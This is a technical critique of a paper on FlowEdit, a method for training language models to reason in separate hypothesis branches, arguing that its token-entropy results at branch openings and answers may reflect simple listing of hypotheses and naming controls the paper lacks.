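Tang and colleagues didn't train Qwen3-4B-Base, which gave the headline result, without the mutual-information terms, so it is unclear how much of its lead over the closed models came from the reference solutions alone. They did vary the weight of these terms. Halving the weight from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered the best exact match by only 0.008, while doubling it to 0.20 lowered the score by 0.034 and made training less stable.

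## Whether uncertainty concentrates inside the branches

FlowEdit's accuracy scores measure how often a model finds every answer to a problem, but not where in a branch the model is uncertain. Using token entropy to examine this, Tang and colleagues report that training moves uncertainty away from the answers and towards the start of each branch. They attribute this shift to the two mutual-information terms. However, a model that only lists hypotheses in varying order could produce much the same pattern, and the paper lacks the controls that would distinguish the two explanations.

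### Two windows of ten tokens

Tang and colleagues used teacher forcing on both the base model and the trained model. They examined the ten tokens after the marker that opens a branch, where the hypothesis begins, and the ten tokens after the separator, where the answer begins. They plotted the mean entropy at each position with 95% confidence intervals, separately for problems with one, two, three and four branches.

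The trained model's entropy was close to zero in the answer window. On problems with two or more branches, it was lower than the base model's at all ten positions, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. In the opening window, the trained model's entropy on these problems was higher than the base model's and declined only gradually over the ten tokens. This gap widened as the number of branches increased from two to four. On problems with one branch, the two models' opening curves coincided.

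The paper presents these results as graphs and gives no values in nats. It also doesn't specify which text the models read, although the reference solutions seem most likely.

### Where the inside of a branch begins

In an appendix, Tang and colleagues place the remaining uncertainty at the tokens that "designate which hypothesis a new flow will encode" (a flow is their term for a branch), not at the tokens that elaborate it. Their abstract says that entropy "concentrates inside each branch" and is amplified at the boundaries, which could mislead someone who read only the abstract into expecting the model to be uncertain throughout a branch.

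Both statements can be true only if the opening counts as part of the branch. In FlowEdit's format it does, because the hypothesis comes between the markers that open and close the branch. On this reading, uncertainty is concentrated at the start of each branch, while the elaboration and the answer are nearly deterministic.

Reading "concentrates" in its other sense, that a distribution narrows, doesn't make the wording accurate, because the subject of the verb in the paper's conclusion is "uncertainty": it is said to concentrate inside each branch. A narrowing distribution would fit the low entropy in the answer window.

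Even the claim that the rest of the branch is nearly deterministic covers tokens outside the two windows. In the backpack problem, the first hypothesis begins "The $40 price tag is correct and the 20% discount applies". Qwen models split numbers into digits, so a ten-token window ends around "and the", before the choice between the two discounts.

The answer window has a similar limit. The reference answer begins "Discounted backpack: 40 × 0.80", and the ten-token window ends at about the multiplication sign. By then, the text has only named the item and repeated the price from the hypothesis. The first result, $32, and the final answer, $42.52, come later. Low entropy in this window therefore shows low uncertainty about how the calculation starts, not about the answer. Tang and colleagues also plot one response for each number of branches, and entropy is low within those answer spans too,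 but these are only four examples.

Neither window covers the decision to stop opening branches. After each branch, the model writes either another opening marker or the end marker, and the opening window starts only after the opening marker. If a model is uncertain whether a problem has three branches or four, that uncertainty falls outside both windows.

### What listing alone predicts

Suppose a model lists K hypotheses in random order and never repeats one. Before branch k, it has already used k − 1 of them, and the remaining K − k + 1 are equally likely to come next. The entropy of the choice is therefore

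H_k = ln(K − k + 1)

The entropy starts at ln K at the first branch and falls to zero at the last, where only one hypothesis is left. The sum over all branches is ln K!, the entropy of a random order of the K hypotheses. The table gives the values in nats.

| Number of branches | First opening | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0 | | | 0.347 |
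| 3 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0 | | 0.597 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.795 |

The average is zero for one branch and grows from two branches to four, as the measured gap does. This calculation doesn't depend on mutual information between hidden states, so a gap that grows with the number of branches may reflect listing alone.

These values are upper limits on the uncertainty about which hypothesis comes next, and the uncertainty is lower when the order is predictable. If a model with two hypotheses follows the problem's order 80% of the time, the entropy at the first opening is 0.500 nats instead of 0.693. The three multi-branch examples that Tang and colleagues print all follow the problem's order. In the backpack solution, for instance, the $40 tag comes before the $50 tag, and for each tag the 20% discount comes before the 30% one. A model that had fully learned to follow the problem's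 order would have no uncertainty about the next hypothesis, and any entropy left at the openings would come from wording.

Wording could also produce a gap that grows with the number of branches. The printed one-branch example has the hypothesis "All given conditions are correct and consistent", which a model can reuse for many problems. The four-branch hypotheses name two facts to trust and two to reject, so their wording can vary more. The groups also contain different problems, so a difference between them may have little to do with the number of branches.

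The backpack example suggests a way to check how much of the gap comes from the choice of hypothesis. If the window captures only the price tag, it shows only the order in which the tags appear. Two tags that each appear twice can be ordered in six ways, so a random order gives ln 6, or 1.792 nats, over four openings. That is 0.448 nats per opening, less than the 0.597 for a problem with three branches and a single conflict. But the measured gap grew from three branches to four, so either most four-branch hypotheses mention both facts early, or something besides the choice of hypothesis contributes to the gap.

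### Whether the two objectives predict the pattern

Tang and colleagues expected both results from their training objectives. Sufficiency, which ties each answer to its hypothesis, should reduce entropy in the answer window to zero. Separation, which reduces what the hypotheses share, should leave probability on the hypotheses not yet used.

However, low answer entropy doesn't establish sufficiency. A model that always answered $42.52 under every hypothesis would have zero entropy in all four answers but fail at sufficiency. The entropy curves measure only how certain each answer is, not whether the answers differ between hypotheses. The exact-match scores are better evidence that they differ.

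The prediction that Tang and colleagues derive from the separation term has a more basic problem. Keeping probability on unused hypotheses requires the model to take the earlier ones into account, and the separation term penalizes this dependence. Independent random choices or a fixed order would avoid the penalty, but neither gives the predicted pattern. With four hypotheses, independent choices would leave an entropy of ln 4 at every opening, and a fixed order would leave none.

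They say the curves match on one-branch problems because there is no pair of hypotheses for separation to act on. Listing predicts the same match, because ln 1 is zero. Neither explanation accounts for how closely the curves coincide, since training on stock phrases should have lowered the trained model's entropy below the base model's.

### The missing controls

The base model is a weak comparison because it had not been trained on the format. The opening marker and the separator are among six tokens that Tang and colleagues added to the vocabulary, so the base model had not learned how they are used. It had also not learned that answers in this dataset tend to start directly with a calculation, such as "Interest =" or "Width =". Ordinary training on the reference solutions would teach both the format and this pattern, and could lower the entropy of the answer window even without the sufficiency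 term.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on what entropy captures in a reasoning trace. According to one study it covers, a high-entropy step may be a real fork or may be noise from a model with too little training on the task. The base model's higher entropy in the answer window could easily be such noise.

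Tang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without one or both of the mutual-information terms, but they report only accuracy for them. They give no entropy curves for the most important control, a model that learned the format from the reference solutions alone. If its entropy on the same text is as high at the openings and as low at the answers as the full method's, the mutual-information terms aren't needed to explain the pattern. Any difference would measure what those terms add.

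Curves for the other versions would help show what causes the effect. If separation keeps the openings uncertain, removing it should lower the opening curve without changing the answer curve. Removing sufficiency should raise the answer curve. These comparisons only require running each saved model over the same solutions, without new training.

Researchers could test the listing explanation directly by training one copy of the model on solutions with the branches in a fixed order and another on the same solutions with the branches in random order. If the explanation is right, only the second copy should approach the values in the table. They could also plot uncertainty at the openings by branch number. Under the listing explanation, uncertainty about the hypothesis should fall to zero by the last opening, a decline that an average over all openings hides.

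Tang and colleagues' prompt for the untrained models already specifies fields labelled "hypothesis" and "answer". Measuring entropy after those labels would also make the test fairer to the base model, because the same content would be in a format it can read.

Models seem able to keep track of a list without special training objectives. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the middle and later layers raised the scores of all three answers. From about layer 28, the models lowered the scores of answers already given. A model would need this mechanism to choose among the remaining hypotheses.

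Yan and Jia also corrupted the tokens of earlier answers and then restored parts of the model's internal activity. Restoration changed the probability of the next answer by up to about 55 percentage points, so the models were using the earlier answers, not just storing them. The analysis covers only lists in which all three answers were correct (122 of 168 countries for Llama). It doesn't measure entropy, and raising the scores of several answers need not make them equally likely, so it supports the idea of listing but not the exact values in the table.

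*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) distinguishes enumeration, where a model writes several responses in one pass and can take earlier ones into account, from parallel sampling, where it writes each response independently. With four equally likely hypotheses, the entropy of the choice is 1.386 nats in every parallel sample, but it averages 0.795 nats over the four choices in an enumeration without repeats. Prompting a model for both, without further training, and measuring these entropies would show how much of the opening pattern comes from the request for a list.

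*Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) describes a different training method that could also serve as a comparison. It matches a set of control tokens to different reasoning traces, trains the model on the best matching, and reports that this preserves distinct ways of reasoning that ordinary fine-tuning merges. If each control token reliably starts one kind of reasoning, the token settles the choice, and the words after it should be less uncertain. FlowEdit uses the same marker for every branch, so the model still has to choose a hypothesis after writing the marker.

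### A choice of order or a choice of answer

A high-entropy opening may change the answer of one branch without changing the response as a whole. Suppose a model always lists all four backpack hypotheses in random order and solves each correctly. The first hypothesis carries 1.386 nats of information about the first price to appear but none about the set of four prices, which is the same in every response. Resampling from the first opening would change only the order of the prices.

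In an ordinary trace that follows one hypothesis and stops, the same choice would determine the outcome and so carry 1.386 nats of information about the final answer. Its token entropy is the same when it determines only the order in which hypotheses are tried.

Real responses lie between these cases because models sometimes leave out a branch. Suppose the model stops after three of the four branches half of the time. The entropy of the set of prices then falls from 1.386 nats before the first opening to 1.242 nats after it, because the hypothesis just written can no longer be the one left out. The choice of first hypothesis therefore gives 0.144 nats of information about the set, roughly a tenth of the choice's own entropy. Tang and colleagues didn't resample from the openings, so we don't know how often a different first hypothesis changes which answers the trained model finds.

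### Openings in ordinary traces and agents

Ordinary reasoning has no markers around its branches, so most of the evidence about where uncertainty lies within them is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that the highest-entropy tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces usually link one part of the reasoning to the next, while the lowest-entropy tokens finish a sentence or word already under way. This resembles the FlowEdit pattern, though Qwen3-8B lacks FlowEdit's objectives. But Wang and colleagues base their finding on word lists and a few annotated traces, in which most tokens serve both functions to some degree.

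Averages over whole branches would not locate the uncertainty much better. Guan and colleagues suggest that a trace's average entropy can serve as a rough count of its transition words. A branch with a high average may contain several changes of direction or one very uncertain opening.

Agents that use tools have clearer boundaries, because each tool call interrupts the model's text. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy in one agent with a search engine and another with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result. It also rose early in the model's initial reasoning, but stayed below its level after tool results. Search results produced more uncertainty than Python output.

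Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to the difference between outside text and the model's own reasoning. Search results contain varied prose, while Python often returns a fixed number. The model can therefore be uncertain at the start of a branch because of what it has just read, even if it isn't choosing between hypotheses. Any unfamiliar text could have the same effect, so high entropy just after a boundary isn't specific to branching.

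*ProCredit* (2026) rewards an agent for each turn that brings a task closer to completion. The researchers measured entropy, in nats, over the full vocabulary for the first 120 tokens after tool feedback. They compared turns that followed an error, turns that followed progress, and turns that followed neither. The agents were Qwen3.5 models working in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's entropy in the first 20 tokens of a turn was 0.235 nats higher after an error than in an ordinary turn. An error often calls for a new approach, so these first tokens are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for the start of a branch. After training, the difference was 0.245 nats with ProCredit and 0.129 with GRPO. The two methods started from the same base model and ended with different increases in uncertainty after errors, although neither had an objective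 for separating branches. This is another reason to compare FlowEdit with other trained models, not just its base.

Entropy after errors also tended to fall again later in the turn. In the 35-billion-parameter model trained by *ProCredit*, it rose early, but by tokens 61 to 120 it was only 0.017 nats higher than in ordinary turns, compared with 0.080 before training. These curves are consistent with the model being uncertain at the start of a turn and less so later. However, they include only turns of at least 120 tokens, and the researchers didn't test whether a different token near the start would have changed the outcome.

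*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) gives one worked example of how entropy changes inside a branch after a model takes it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a question from a finance exam, and the method explored alternatives at two uncertain positions. At the second, it chose a token other than the most likely one. Entropy then declined until the next spike, and the answer was correct. When the model always took the most likely token, entropy stayed higher and kept fluctuating, and the answer was wrong. Uncertainty can therefore fall after a branch begins or persist throughout it, though one selected example doesn't show how common either is.

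Tree-search methods give less direct evidence because they use entropy mainly to decide where to branch. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* compares the continuations by their meaning rather than by the entropy within them, and it doesn't report whether its clusters of high-entropy tokens open new lines of reasoning.

Many uncertain tokens near an opening may reflect only a choice of grammar. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) notes that a model can have high entropy at words such as "the" and "it" because several sentence structures are still possible. Its method therefore branches at a high-entropy token only if the most likely token also passes a test of importance. FlowEdit's openings could contain the same uncertainty, since a hypothesis about the $40 tag might start with "The", "If" or "Sarah".

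Not all decisions fall at the boundaries, either. *APPO* (2026), another training method for agents, resamples from positions within the text instead of only after tool calls. It chooses these positions using a score that combines token entropy and a measure of how the token chosen there affects the likelihood of later text, because entropy alone may reflect word choice. In the GPT-3.5 experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the decisive name "Mia" also came partway through the text.
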